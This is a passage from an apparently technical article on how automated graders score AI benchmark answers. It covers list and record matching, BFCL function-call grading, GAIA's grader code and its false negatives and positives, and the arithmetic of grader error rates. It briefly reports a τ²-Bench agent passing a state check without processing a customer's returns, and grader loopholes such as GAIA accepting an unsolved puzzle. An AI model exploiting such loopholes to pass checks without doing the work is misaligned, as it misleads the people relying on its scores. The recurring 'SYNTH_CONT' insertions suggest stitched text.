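*SGR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, reports both pairwise order and F1 for this reason. Neither score would be enough alone, since the last response has perfect order but misses three items. *LitXBench* (2026), which covers experiments described in scientific papers, uses edit distance to compare processing steps, where order matters, and ignores order for materials and measurements.

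A common programming mistake is to compare lists with Python's `zip` without checking that their lengths match. `zip` pairs up elements only until the shorter list runs out, so the program accepts "2" when the reference is "2, 2, 3". It even accepts an empty list, because Python's `all` function returns true when there is nothing to test.

### Pairing elements that match only approximately

If elements have to match exactly, an unordered comparison only has to count how often each one occurs. With a tolerance, one element may match several others, and the program has to choose which one to pair it with. Suppose the reference is 10.0 and 10.4, the absolute tolerance is 0.3, and the model answers 10.15 and 9.8. The answer should pass, since 10.15 is within 0.3 of 10.4 and 9.8 is within 0.3 of 10.0.

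A greedy program pairs each element with the closest one still available in the other list. It pairs 10.15 with 10.0, which is nearer than 10.4. That leaves 9.8 to be compared with 10.4, a difference of 0.6, so the program rejects a correct list. Starting with the closest pair overall doesn't help, because that pair is also 10.15 and 10.0.

For plain numbers, sorting both lists and comparing by position solves the problem, as long as the program sorts them as numbers (as text, "10.15" comes before "9.8"). Names and records have no such natural order, so many graders use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total penalty without trying every combination. The penalty should reflect what the grader counts. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, minimises the number of mismatched cells. A program that minimised total numerical distance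 instead could accept one pair that is far apart because it makes several others very close, and end up with fewer acceptable matches.

The other usual method is to pair records by a key, a field that identifies each one. The two methods can score the same mistake differently. Suppose an invoice lists 10 bolts at €5 and 20 nuts at €8, and the model swaps the two names. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the records whose quantities and prices match, so four of the six cells are correct. If records are paired by name, only the two names are correct.

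A misspelt key leaves a whole record unmatched, so the record counts as both missing and extra. Repeated keys can push a score above 100%. If two reference records and two response records all have the key "Kim", an ordinary database join produces four matches from two records, which would be a precision of 200%. *Ko-WideSearch* prevents this by matching rows one to one. A different benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (2026), for complex documents, uses a language model to match items. This handles rewording but loses the reproducibility of fixed rules.

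### Keys, nested values and types

Dictionaries with clear keys avoid the pairing problem because the grader compares values stored under the same key. Most problems come from differences in key names and value types. The table shows how Python's equality test treats some common differences in parsed JSON.

| Difference | Reference | Response | Python's `==` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in another order | `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` | `{"b": 2, "a": 1}` | equal |
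| Renamed key | `{"qty": 3}` | `{"quantity": 3}` | different |
| Extra key | `{"qty": 3}` | `{"qty": 3, "unit": "kg"}` | different |
| Absent key instead of null | `{"fax": null}` | `{}` | different |
| Text instead of a number | `{"qty": 3}` | `{"qty": "3"}` | different |
| Decimal instead of an integer | `{"qty": 3}` | `{"qty": 3.0}` | equal |
| True instead of 1 | `{"qty": 1}` | `{"qty": true}` | equal |

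Under a strict rule, a renamed key counts as two errors, one missing key and one extra key. The simplest remedy is to give the model a schema, a formal description of the keys and types it should return, so that a wrong name is a failure to follow instructions. Whether the string "3" should pass for the number 3 depends on who will use the output, since a person won't notice the difference but a program may crash. *The Structured Output Benchmark* gives type its own score, the share of values with the type that the schema expects, so a reader can see type errors separately from other errors.

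The JSON function in NVIDIA's library tests only whether a response fits the schema, not whether the answer is correct. In the documentation's example, `{"answer": "42"}` scores 1.0 because the key "answer" is there, and any other value would have scored the same.

The business-document benchmark *ExtractBench* treats an absent key as an explicit null and gives credit when null is correct. This is fair to a model that leaves out empty fields, but it also means that if six of a form's ten fields are blank, an empty dictionary gets 60% of the form right. Reporting accuracy on the filled fields separately would reveal this.

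Comparing nested values requires a program that applies comparison rules at each level, and the rules may have to change between levels. For example, the order of authors within a record may matter even if the order of records does not. *PUMA* avoids most of this by allowing only flat dictionaries, whose fields hold single values or lists of single values. However, its crude text rule deletes everything except letters and digits, so the strings "3.5" and "35" match, as they did under the SQuAD rules.

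### All-or-nothing scoring

The strictest way to combine the results is to accept the answer only if every element matches. This suits questions where an incomplete answer is useless, but one wrongly rejected element fails the whole answer. If a grader has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct element, independently of the others, it rejects a fully correct ten-element list with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

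| Elements in a fully correct list | Chance that the grader rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

In practice, grading errors tend to occur together. If the grader can't parse a unit and the model writes that unit after every number, all ten elements fail at once. For a given error rate per element, the grader therefore rejects fewer correct lists than it would if the errors were independent. The minimum is 2%, the same as the error rate per element, and it is reached when the errors always coincide.

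Mistakes in the reference answers have the same effect. *VAREX* reports 91 documents, 5% of its total, on which none of 18 models got a perfect score, and attributes this largely to leftover errors in the reference data. A typical document has 11 fields, so if errors fell independently, one wrong reference value in about every 200 would be enough to affect 5% of the documents.

*WideSearch* (2025) grades very large answers. Each of its 200 tasks asks an agent to fill in a table with information from the web. One table lists every concert that Taylor Swift gave between 2010 and May 2025 and has 533 rows. The English tasks average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. A task counts as a success only if the whole table is right, so an agent that gets 4,999 of 5,000 facts right fails. People working alone succeeded on 20% of the tasks they tried.

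The grader compares some columns by fixed rules and others with a language model, and it agreed with human experts on about 98% of items. That is good for grading single cells but is weak evidence of accuracy on whole tables. If the grader wrongly rejected just 0.1% of correct cells, independently, a perfect table of 939 cells would fail 61% of the time. The agreement figure may also somewhat overstate the grader's accuracy, because the developers had revised each task until the automatic and human scores for a sample response were at least 95% similar.

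### Partial credit

Giving credit for each element makes a single grading error matter less. The main choice is what to divide by. Suppose the reference has five items and the model lists six, four of them correct. All-or-nothing scoring gives this answer 0, whereas recall is 4/5 (80%), precision is 4/6 (67%) and F1 is 8/11 (73%).

Grading by recall alone rewards a model for listing everything. If three of 50 candidate drugs are correct and the model names all 50, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 6% and its F1 is 11%. A model that names three drugs and gets two right gives a much more useful answer, yet its recall is only 67%. Its F1 is also 67%. Grading by precision alone rewards a model for giving only the one item most likely to be right.

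Some graders still measure only recall. *AgenticIE*, for example, gives zero for each missing key and ignores extra ones. This does little harm when a schema fixes the keys, but when the model chooses them, the model could add doubtful entries without losing points. Model-based graders can also be lenient by accepting incomplete answers. Tao and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 accepting an answer with only some of the required solutions.

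A table's score also depends on whether the grader counts correct cells or correct rows. If a table of ten rows and five columns has ten wrong cells, 80% of its cells are right wherever the errors fall. But 80% of its rows are right if the errors fill two rows, and none are right if every row has one error.

*WideSearch* reports success on whole tables, F1 over rows and F1 over cells. *A-MapReduce* (2026), which tests an agent system on the same tasks, gives the formulas. The formulas treat rows as a set and cells as a multiset, because a value such as "Australia" can correctly appear many times. The table gives average scores from *WideSearch*, with both models working as teams of agents.

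| | Whole tables | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| One person | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

o3 comes first on whole tables and Claude on cells. The gap on whole tables is only 1.5 points over 200 tasks and could be chance. But someone choosing a model to draft a table for a person to check should look at the cell score, and someone who wants to use the table unchecked should look at the first column. Partial credit can also hide a value judgement in its weights. *LitXBench* gives measurements half of its overall score, process conditions a fifth, and materials and microstructures 15% each.

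### Matching function calls

When a model uses a tool, it writes a function call, which is in effect a name and a dictionary of arguments. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard test of this skill. For most single calls, its grader parses the call into a syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from code, and compares the tree's parts with a reference, without running the function.

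In one question, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a die lands on six 60% of the time and the user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Several later works describe the rules for comparing calls:

- The function name must match exactly, including capitals, according to *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules as instructions for a judge model.
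- Required arguments must be present, and an argument that the function doesn't define makes the call fail. The unofficial *bfcl guide* adds that an integer may stand in for a decimal.
- A list inside an argument must have its elements in the reference order, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) notes.
- If the task needs several parallel calls, they may come in any order, but all of them must be right.

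All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for the arguments of a function call. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order to buy 150 shares. A model that writes "Sell" instead of "Buy" gets three of the four arguments right but does the opposite of what the user asked. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) scores argument names and values separately, which is more useful for finding out why a small model fails than for deciding whether to trust it.

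Agarwal and colleagues, at Microsoft, wanted to use the BFCL grader on other collections of function calls and found that it rejected many correct calls. It rejected the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference listed them in the opposite order. It rejected a call that left out `page=0`, although the function's description gave 0 as the default. It also rejected a table of numbers identical to the reference. BFCL stores each reference value inside a list of acceptable alternatives, so the grader treated the table's three rows as alternative answers and required the response to equal one of them.

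They wrote a revised grader and ran both on the same output from GPT-5.3-chat.

| Collection | Entries | BFCL grader | Revised grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn tasks | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% |

The large gaps come from using the grader on data it wasn't written for. For example, BFCL calls a dictionary type "dict", and the grader crashed when a schema used the standard name "object". Inputs the grader can't handle are scored as wrong answers. On BFCL's own tasks, the difference is 2.6 points.

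The revised grader can also misgrade answers. It ignores order in every flat list, so it would accept a latitude and longitude that had been swapped. It also accepts a multi-word string if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference. Agarwal and colleagues checked the grader with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a judge model, but they don't report an error rate. For one collection, they used a version that also checks the order of calls, because a call to change folder may have to come before a call to read a file.

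For its longer tasks, BFCL runs the model's calls in a simulated system and compares the final state with a reference state, which amounts to comparing two large nested dictionaries. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 BFCL tasks attempted by one model and disagreed with 40 of the grader's verdicts. One cause was that the grader compared whole objects when only some of their fields mattered to the request.

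An agent that does nothing can also pass a state comparison. In τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing the returns. The expected state matched the starting state, so the agent passed.

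## How the steps are combined in one grader

A grader that can compare text, numbers and lists also needs a rule for choosing which comparison to use. It can choose one based on the type of answer, or it can try several and accept the answer if any of them finds a match. This rule affects which errors the grader makes, even if every comparison works as intended.

The grader for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, is a short program that chooses a comparison method based on the type of answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that often require browsing the web or reading files, but each has a single short answer.

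### The three branches of the GAIA grader

The grader receives two strings, the model's final answer and the reference answer. It does no extraction, because people who enter the leaderboard upload a file of final answers and have to pick these out of the responses themselves. The form of the reference answer decides which of three branches the program follows:

1. If Python can read the reference as a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the model's answer and converts it to a number too. It accepts the answer only if the two numbers are exactly equal. If the conversion fails, it uses infinity as the model's number.
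2. If the reference is not a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as an ordered list. It splits both answers at those characters and rejects the answer if the lists have different lengths. Otherwise it compares the elements in order, and all of them have to match. It compares numbers as in the first branch. For text, it ignores capitals and spaces but keeps punctuation.
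3. In all other cases, the program deletes spaces and punctuation from both answers, changes capitals to lower case, and tests whether the results are identical.

The answer "1/2 cm", which passed the grader in the snail example, would fail this one because the reference, 0.5, is a number and Python can't convert "1/2 cm" to a number.

Because the grader chooses the branch from the reference answer, a model can't get a looser comparison by writing its answer in an unusual form. Other projects have reused the code. The testing package described in EvalScope's *GAIA* contains an exact copy, and OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* adds a language model as a fallback.

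The prompt includes an answer template that matches these branches. The model must finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by "a number OR as few words as possible OR a comma separated list". It must also leave commas and units out of numbers, and articles and abbreviations out of text, unless the question requires them. These instructions matter because the grader has no rule for deleting "hours" or "the". For single numbers, the grader accepts some answers that break the template. In an example from Mialon and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "$89706.00" and passed because the grader deletes the dollar sign.

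### Errors that follow from the code

The table shows errors derived by reading the code. They are not reported incidents, and the answers are invented.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | What the grader compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 hours | 17 and infinity | false negative |
| 1200, 3 | 1,200, 3 | a list of two and a list of three | false negative |
| Paris, France | Paris | a list of two and a list of one | false negative |
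| Nan | Nan | "not a number" and itself | false negative |
| 1.5 km | 15 km | "15km" and "15km" | false positive |
| C++ | C | "c" and "c" | false positive |
| Infinity | no idea | infinity and infinity | false positive |
| None | (missing) | "none" and "none" | false positive |

Nan is a province of Thailand, but Python reads the word as a special value meaning "not a number". This value never equals anything, including itself, so the grader would reject every answer to a question whose reference answer is "Nan". The "Infinity" error occurs because the program signals a failed conversion with an ordinary value that can also be the right answer. Similarly, the program replaces a missing answer with the word "None", which the grader marks correct if the reference answer is "None".

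A model that follows the template avoids the first two errors. The template doesn't help with "Paris, France", and may make that error more likely, because "Paris" uses fewer words. It can't prevent the false positives either, because they come from how the reference is written. Whoever writes the reference answers therefore has to know how the code will parse them. For example, the code handles "1.5" correctly but removes the decimal point from "1.5 km".

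On one sample question in the GAIA paper, the grader rejects a correct answer that follows the formatting instructions. The question asks for an astronaut's surname and the minutes he spent in space, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The grader splits "White; 5,876" at the comma as well as the semicolon, so it finds three elements where the printed reference, "White; 5876", has two. A model passes if it ignores the instruction and leaves out the comma.

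The same text can also pass alone and fail in a list. The answer "St Louis" matches the reference "St. Louis" because the third branch deletes the full stop, but "St Louis, Chicago" fails against "St. Louis, Chicago" because the second branch keeps the full stop.

The user amedhat reported one flaw of this kind in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*. One question asks the model to find where the spaces belong in a run of letters, and the correct answer is "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." The grader deletes all spaces before comparing, so it would also accept the unsolved puzzle copied from the question. A member of the GAIA team first replied that a model would still need to understand the task to get a match, then agreed that they had overlooked this question when they designed the grader.

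Such errors probably mattered little in 2023, when GPT-4 with plugins solved 15% of the questions. By June 2026 the top entry on GAIA's leaderboard had scored 93.36% on the test set of about 300 questions, so it had failed only about 20. Each wrong rejection lowers a score by about a third of a percentage point, and five would make up a quarter of that entry's failures. Outsiders can't check how many answers were wrongly rejected, because the test answers are private.

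### Choosing one check or trying several

GAIA's method depends on guessing the right type. Once the program has decided that "Paris, France" is a list, it never tries comparing the answer as text. Let g be the share of correct answers for which the grader picks the wrong check, m the share that the right check rejects, and w the share that the wrong check rejects. The false-negative rate is then

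(1 − g) × m + g × w

If a grader picks the wrong check for 5% of correct answers, and the right check rejects 2% of the correct answers it is given while the wrong one rejects 95%, the grader rejects 6.65% of correct answers overall. Picking the wrong check accounts for 4.75 percentage points of that, so improving the right check could remove at most 1.9 points. A benchmark can avoid most wrong picks by storing the answer type with each question, so that the program doesn't have to infer it from a comma in the answer.

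Mathematics graders more often try several checks and accept the answer if any of them succeeds. Cobi Inc's *Math Grader* accepts an answer if its normalised text matches the reference's, or if the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. If the reference is x + 1, the answer 1 + x fails the first test but passes the second, so nobody has to choose the right test in advance.

The disadvantage is that one lenient check can let a wrong answer through. The grader that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 in Xin's audit worked this way. Its text comparison rejected 10,001 and its algebraic check would have too, but its numeric check accepted it. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The combined grader accepted 16% of them, all for reference answers of at least 10,000, while the other three graders in the audit accepted none.

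Some graders fall between the two methods. *Omni-R1* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for training a model that reasons with images. It compares answers first as numbers, then algebraically, then by cautious text matching, and finally by special rules for cases such as option letters. If several checks apply, the most reliable one takes priority. Cobi's grader also has vetoes. If both answers are fractions, they must be written identically, so it rejects 2/4 for 1/2 without running the algebraic check, which would have found them equal.

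### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose a grader has k checks. Check i rejects a correct answer with probability mᵢ and accepts a wrong one with probability fᵢ, and the checks err independently of each other. If the grader accepts an answer when any check succeeds, its error rates are:

- **False negatives:** m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ
- **False positives:** 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)

If an answer must pass every check, the formulas swap. The false-negative rate becomes 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₖ), and the false-positive rate becomes f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ.

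The table shows the results of these formulas for three checks that each reject 10% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones. It also shows the range of possible rates if the errors aren't independent.

| The grader accepts if | False negatives, independent | Possible range | False positives, independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any check succeeds | 0.1% | 0% to 10% | 2.97% | 1% to 3% |
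| all checks succeed | 27.1% | 10% to 30% | 0.0001% | 0% to 1% |

If a grader accepts any answer that passes at least one check, errors that are independent across checks give close to the lowest possible false-negative rate and close to the highest possible false-positive rate. If all three checks failed on the same correct answers, the grader would still reject 10% of correct answers, a hundred times the rate the formula predicts.

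The benefit of accepting an answer when any check succeeds also depends on the model, because doing so can make a strong model's score more accurate and a weak model's score less accurate. With the independent rates, moving from one check to three recovers 9.9% of the correct answers and accepts another 1.97% of the wrong ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this adds 8.9 percentage points to the score from correct answers and 0.2 from wrong ones. For a model that is right 10% of the time, it adds 1.0 point from correct answers and 1.8 from wrong ones.

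### Why checks fail together

The checks in one grader usually receive the same extracted text, so an extraction mistake makes all of them compare the wrong text. They often share normalisation rules too, so a rule that deletes a minus sign gives every later check the wrong value.

Graders from different projects may share code. According to the opening comment in a copy of the `math_equal` grader uploaded by hjkim00, most of its logic comes from the original MATH release, and it also borrows from four other projects, including DeepSeek-Math. Combining this grader with DeepSeek-Math's own would add less protection than combining two graders written independently.

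In Xin's results, the string normaliser from DeepSeek-Math and the combined grader may share errors. Each failed on exactly 694 of 15,704 answers that differed from the reference only in spacing or punctuation. If their failures had been independent, they would both have failed on only about 31 answers. The equal totals don't prove that they failed on the same answers, but would be an odd coincidence otherwise.

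Checks built for different formats can also complement each other better than they would if their errors were independent. Xin ran Math-Verify in one configuration that reads LaTeX and another that reads plain expressions, and the two disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Every pair was equivalent by construction, so accepting a pair when either configuration succeeded would have been right in all of those disagreements. The grader that rescued CRISP-trained models' answers by running Math-Verify twice relied on the same kind of difference.

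Requiring an answer to pass more checks lowers false positives, though some checks help more than others. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) added checks one at a time to graders and ran them on answers known to be wrong. A mathematics grader that took the first number in the response accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring an answer marker reduced this to 28. The next check, apparently for contradictory answers, rejected none of those 28, but a stricter rule for reading numbers rejected them all. For function calls, a grader that checked only the argument names accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding checks on the tool's name, the argument values, extra arguments and duplicates reduced this to 62, and an exact comparison reduced it to zero. These counts include only wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers the extra checks would reject.

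The grader in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) requires a boxed answer, a successful parse in the expected form, algebraic equality and agreement from Math-Verify, and gives no credit if any stage fails. It produced no false positives in 400 responses, which puts the likely upper limit at 3/400, or 0.75%, of all responses. If only half of the responses were wrong, the limit would be 1.5% of wrong answers. However, about 68% of the responses that GPT-5.5 accepted and the strict grader rejected were either correct answers that the grader couldn't parse or match, or cases with a faulty reference answer.

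The strict method was reasonable there because the study compared models' success rates under different conditions, and a lenient judge would have credited unfinished work more often in some conditions than in others. Rejecting that many correct answers seems harder to justify for a public ranking.

### When the order of steps matters

The order of the checks affects only the running time if every check receives the original text and the grader accepts an answer that passes any check. Order can change the verdict if a step rewrites the text for later steps, or if a check can reject an answer before later checks run.

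Deleting punctuation before reading numbers is the clearest case of harmful rewriting.

| Original text | Value if the program reads it first | Text after deleting punctuation | Value if the program reads it second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| -5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5e-1 | 0.5 | 5e1 | 50 |

Deleting punctuation before checking for a number turns 1.5 into 15. A grader that does this to both answers accepts 15 when the correct answer is 1.5, and one that does it only to the model's answer rejects a correct 1.5. GAIA's grader avoids the problem for plain numbers because it checks for a number before it deletes any punctuation. DROP's normalisation failed for a related reason, since it converted numbers before separating them from the surrounding text.

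Commas cause a similar conflict because they can separate either thousands or list elements. Cobi's grader removes thousands separators before it splits a list, so it can read "(1,200, 3)" as two elements, where GAIA's grader finds three. But removing the commas first also turns a pair written without a space, such as "(100,200)", into the single number 100200. Neither order is right for every answer, so it is safer to ask for list elements to be separated by something other than a comma.

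In `math_equal`, an early check can decide the result before later checks run. The function deletes commas and tests for numbers before it looks for lists, so if the reference is the two roots "1,2" and the model answers 12, it reads both as the number 12 and accepts the answer. If both answers look like numbers but have different values, it rejects the answer without trying algebra. This saves time and is usually correct, but no later check can correct a misread number. Like the GAIA errors in the table, the "1,2" error is inferred from the code, not taken from a reported incident.

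### Why a crash is not a rejection

Many graders mark an answer wrong when a check crashes or times out, even though the check has not shown that the answer is wrong. Cobi's grader returns "not equal" whenever its algebra step raises an error. It also skips that step and returns "not equal" if the expressions contain more than two different letters, because SymPy might hang. It therefore rejects z + y + x when the reference is x + y + z. It counts the letters in "sin" too, so it never uses algebra on an answer that contains sin(x).

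A grader that combines several checks needs three possible outcomes to handle crashes properly: accept, reject and no verdict. If one passing check is enough, the grader should accept when any check accepts, even if another has crashed. It should reject only when every check has run and rejected the answer. Otherwise, it has no verdict. If every check must pass, the grader should reject when any check rejects, and a crash leaves it without a verdict only when no other check has rejected the answer.

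A crash at least makes the problem visible. In *Error at test submission*, dangmn reported that GAIA's leaderboard rejected a whole file of answers and showed only the word "Error". The file contained some empty values and one answer stored as an integer instead of text, which the grader's text functions can't process. The integer may well have been correct, but if the program had silently counted it as wrong, dangmn would have had no reason to look for the problem.

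Under the *Scoring Policy* in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing library, an answer counts against the model if it is wrong or doesn't follow the requested format, but an error in the grading code does not. In the policy's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one grading error and one case where a judge model gave no usable verdict. The library reports an accuracy of 1/2 instead of 1/4 and records the last two cases separately.

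In the earlier example of 100 responses, leaving out those without a verdict would raise the score only from 50% to 52.6%, when the true score was 60%. It can also favour a model whose wrong answers are garbled enough to crash the grader. The policy guards against this by treating bad formatting as the model's fault, but a rule-based grader often can't distinguish a malformed answer from a correct one in a form its parser doesn't support. In Xin's audit, for example, every set that the combined grader couldn't handle was a correct answer. A person has to read such cases, repair the grader and run it again on the saved responses. By default, the Institute's library stops the run at the first error, which makes errors hard to overlook.

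## How often these graders err, and the effect on scores and training

The error rates in the previous section's formulas were invented. Researchers have measured real ones, mostly for mathematics graders. Their best-known figures for wrongly rejected answers are 14%, 38.5% and a range from 5% to 46%, but these don't all describe the same error.

### Labelled responses

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured how many correct answers three rule-based graders accept. The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used to train models in mathematical reasoning and gathered 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response by comparing its answer with the reference. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

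The table shows recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models. The last column comes from a separate test on questions from fields such as physics and finance.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly compares strings) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
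| Qwen | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The 86% that the study highlights is the average for the weakest grader. The two graders that parse mathematical notation reject 7% or 8% of correct answers, about half as many as the weakest. All three do worse on Skywork-OR1, which has harder problems, and much worse on general science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Another wrote out n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference used the binomial coefficient "n choose 4".

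Math-Verify's recall was also lower on the two models that reason at length (92% on average) than on the two weaker models. The researchers think this is because stronger models solve complex problems whose answers the rules can't match. If so, the errors come more from the problems than from the stronger models' writing style, but they still lower those models' scores.

Precision was about 99% or higher for every grader on the mathematics problems, but a grader with 99% precision can still accept more than 1% of wrong answers. For example, if 80 of 100 responses are correct and the grader has 93% recall, it accepts about 74 correct answers and 0.75 wrong ones. Only 20 answers are wrong, so its false-positive rate is nearly 4%.

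GPT-4o labelled answers by comparing them with the reference, so the study can't show how often the reference itself was wrong. GPT-4o's instructions also included an answer that a program had already extracted, so the labels may miss some extraction failures.

### The share of rejections that were correct

*TinyV* reports a figure that sounds much worse, that 38.5% of the responses one rule-based grader rejected were correct. The model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and the grader, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models rechecked the rejected responses, and both marked 87,000 of them as correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

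The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of the correct ones, so the two can differ widely. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 responses from each of two models and rejects every wrong answer and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 900 | 300 |
| Correct responses that the grader rejects (5%) | 45 | 15 |
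| Wrong responses that the grader rejects | 100 | 700 |
| Share of rejections that were correct | 31% | 2% |

The grader is equally accurate on both models, but the share of rejected answers that were actually correct is 15 times higher for the strong model, because that model gives few wrong answers.

The counts in *TinyV* allow a rough estimate of the false-negative rate. There were four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were correct, the grader rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct responses, or 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some responses had no boxed answer and a rejection counted as an error only if the two language models agreed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar measurement, in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted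 no wrong ones.

On ordinary mathematics problems, these graders seem to reject between 5% and 15% of correct answers. *TinyV* found that the most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, such as the answer "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation came next. In the collection with the most errors, a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

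### Rewritten reference answers

Both of those studies relied on language models to decide which answers were correct. Xin's audit, cited earlier for individual errors, avoids this by rewriting reference answers. Some rewrites follow a rule that can't change the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in another notation, so a grader that rejects the rewritten answer must be wrong. Other rewrites change the meaning, and a grader that accepts one must also be wrong.

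Xin applied 43 such rules to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. Of the rewrites that kept the meaning and that each grader was meant to handle, Math-Verify set to read plain expressions accepted the smallest share, 53.8%, and DeepSeek-Math's string normaliser accepted the largest, 95.2%. Math-Verify with its default LaTeX setting accepted 79.9%, and changes to spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of its failures. For example, it accepted a typeset ½ but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

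These percentages don't predict how many marks a model will lose, because models produce the rewrites less often than Xin's rules do. About half of the rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, and a model that puts its answer in a box will seldom put a full stop inside it. The table recalculates two of the results as if such changes affected only 5% of answers, which is an invented figure.

| Grader | Rejects, spacing and punctuation | Rejects, other rewrites | Accepts, Xin's mix | Accepts, 5% spacing and punctuation |
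|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 4.4% | 5.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 37.2% | 2.8% | 79.9% | 95.5% |

A 15-point gap disappears, and Math-Verify comes out slightly ahead. The comparison also favours the normaliser, because Xin didn't count its failures on sets and unreduced fractions, which it isn't meant to handle. The audit is therefore much better for finding which answers a grader gets wrong than for ranking graders.

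False positive rates also depend on the dataset. The combined grader accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but it accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. It would therefore accept none on AIME, where every answer is below 1,000, but could accept close to 100% on questions about company revenue.

In a second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) collected about 200,000 natural responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and graded them under four sets of rules. Exact match accepted 24.7% and the most flexible rules accepted 26.3%. That is a difference of only 1.6 points, but it means exact match accepted about 6% fewer responses. If a model that scored 90% under the flexible rules lost marks at the same rate, its score would drop by more than five points under exact match. The comparison misses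 correct answers that all four sets of rules rejected.

### From error rates to a benchmark score

Let a be a model's true accuracy, FNR the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The score has two parts, the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts:

observed accuracy = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

In the first section's example of 100 hand-checked responses, the true accuracy was 60%. If answers without a verdict count as rejected, the FNR was 20% (12 of 60 correct responses) and the FPR was 5% (2 of 40 incorrect ones). The formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, which matches the benchmark's reported score.

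*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same relation for model-based graders and rearranges it into the equivalent of

observed accuracy = FPR + J × a, where J = 1 − FNR − FPR

The score is therefore linear in a. J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With the table's FNR of 14% and FPR of 1%, J is 0.85.

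| True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 18.0% |
| 60% | 52.0% |
| 70% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 86.0% |

The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If J is 0.85, models with true scores of 60% and 70% appear 8.5 points apart instead of 10. Because the gap is smaller and the scores vary slightly more by chance, a researcher who tests each model on an independent sample of questions would need about 50% more questions to detect the gap with the same confidence.

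No model can be expected to score above 1 − FNR, which is 86% here, so a benchmark that seems to have stalled at 86% may have been solved. Well before a model reaches that ceiling, its remaining failures stop being informative. If a model is right 98% of the time, this grader rejects 15.7% of its answers, and 87% of those rejections are mistakes. Grading errors similarly came to dominate the failures on CORE-Bench.

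### How two models swap places

If a grader has the same error rates for every model and accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the better model still has the higher expected score. This order can change when the error rates differ between models.

| | True accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
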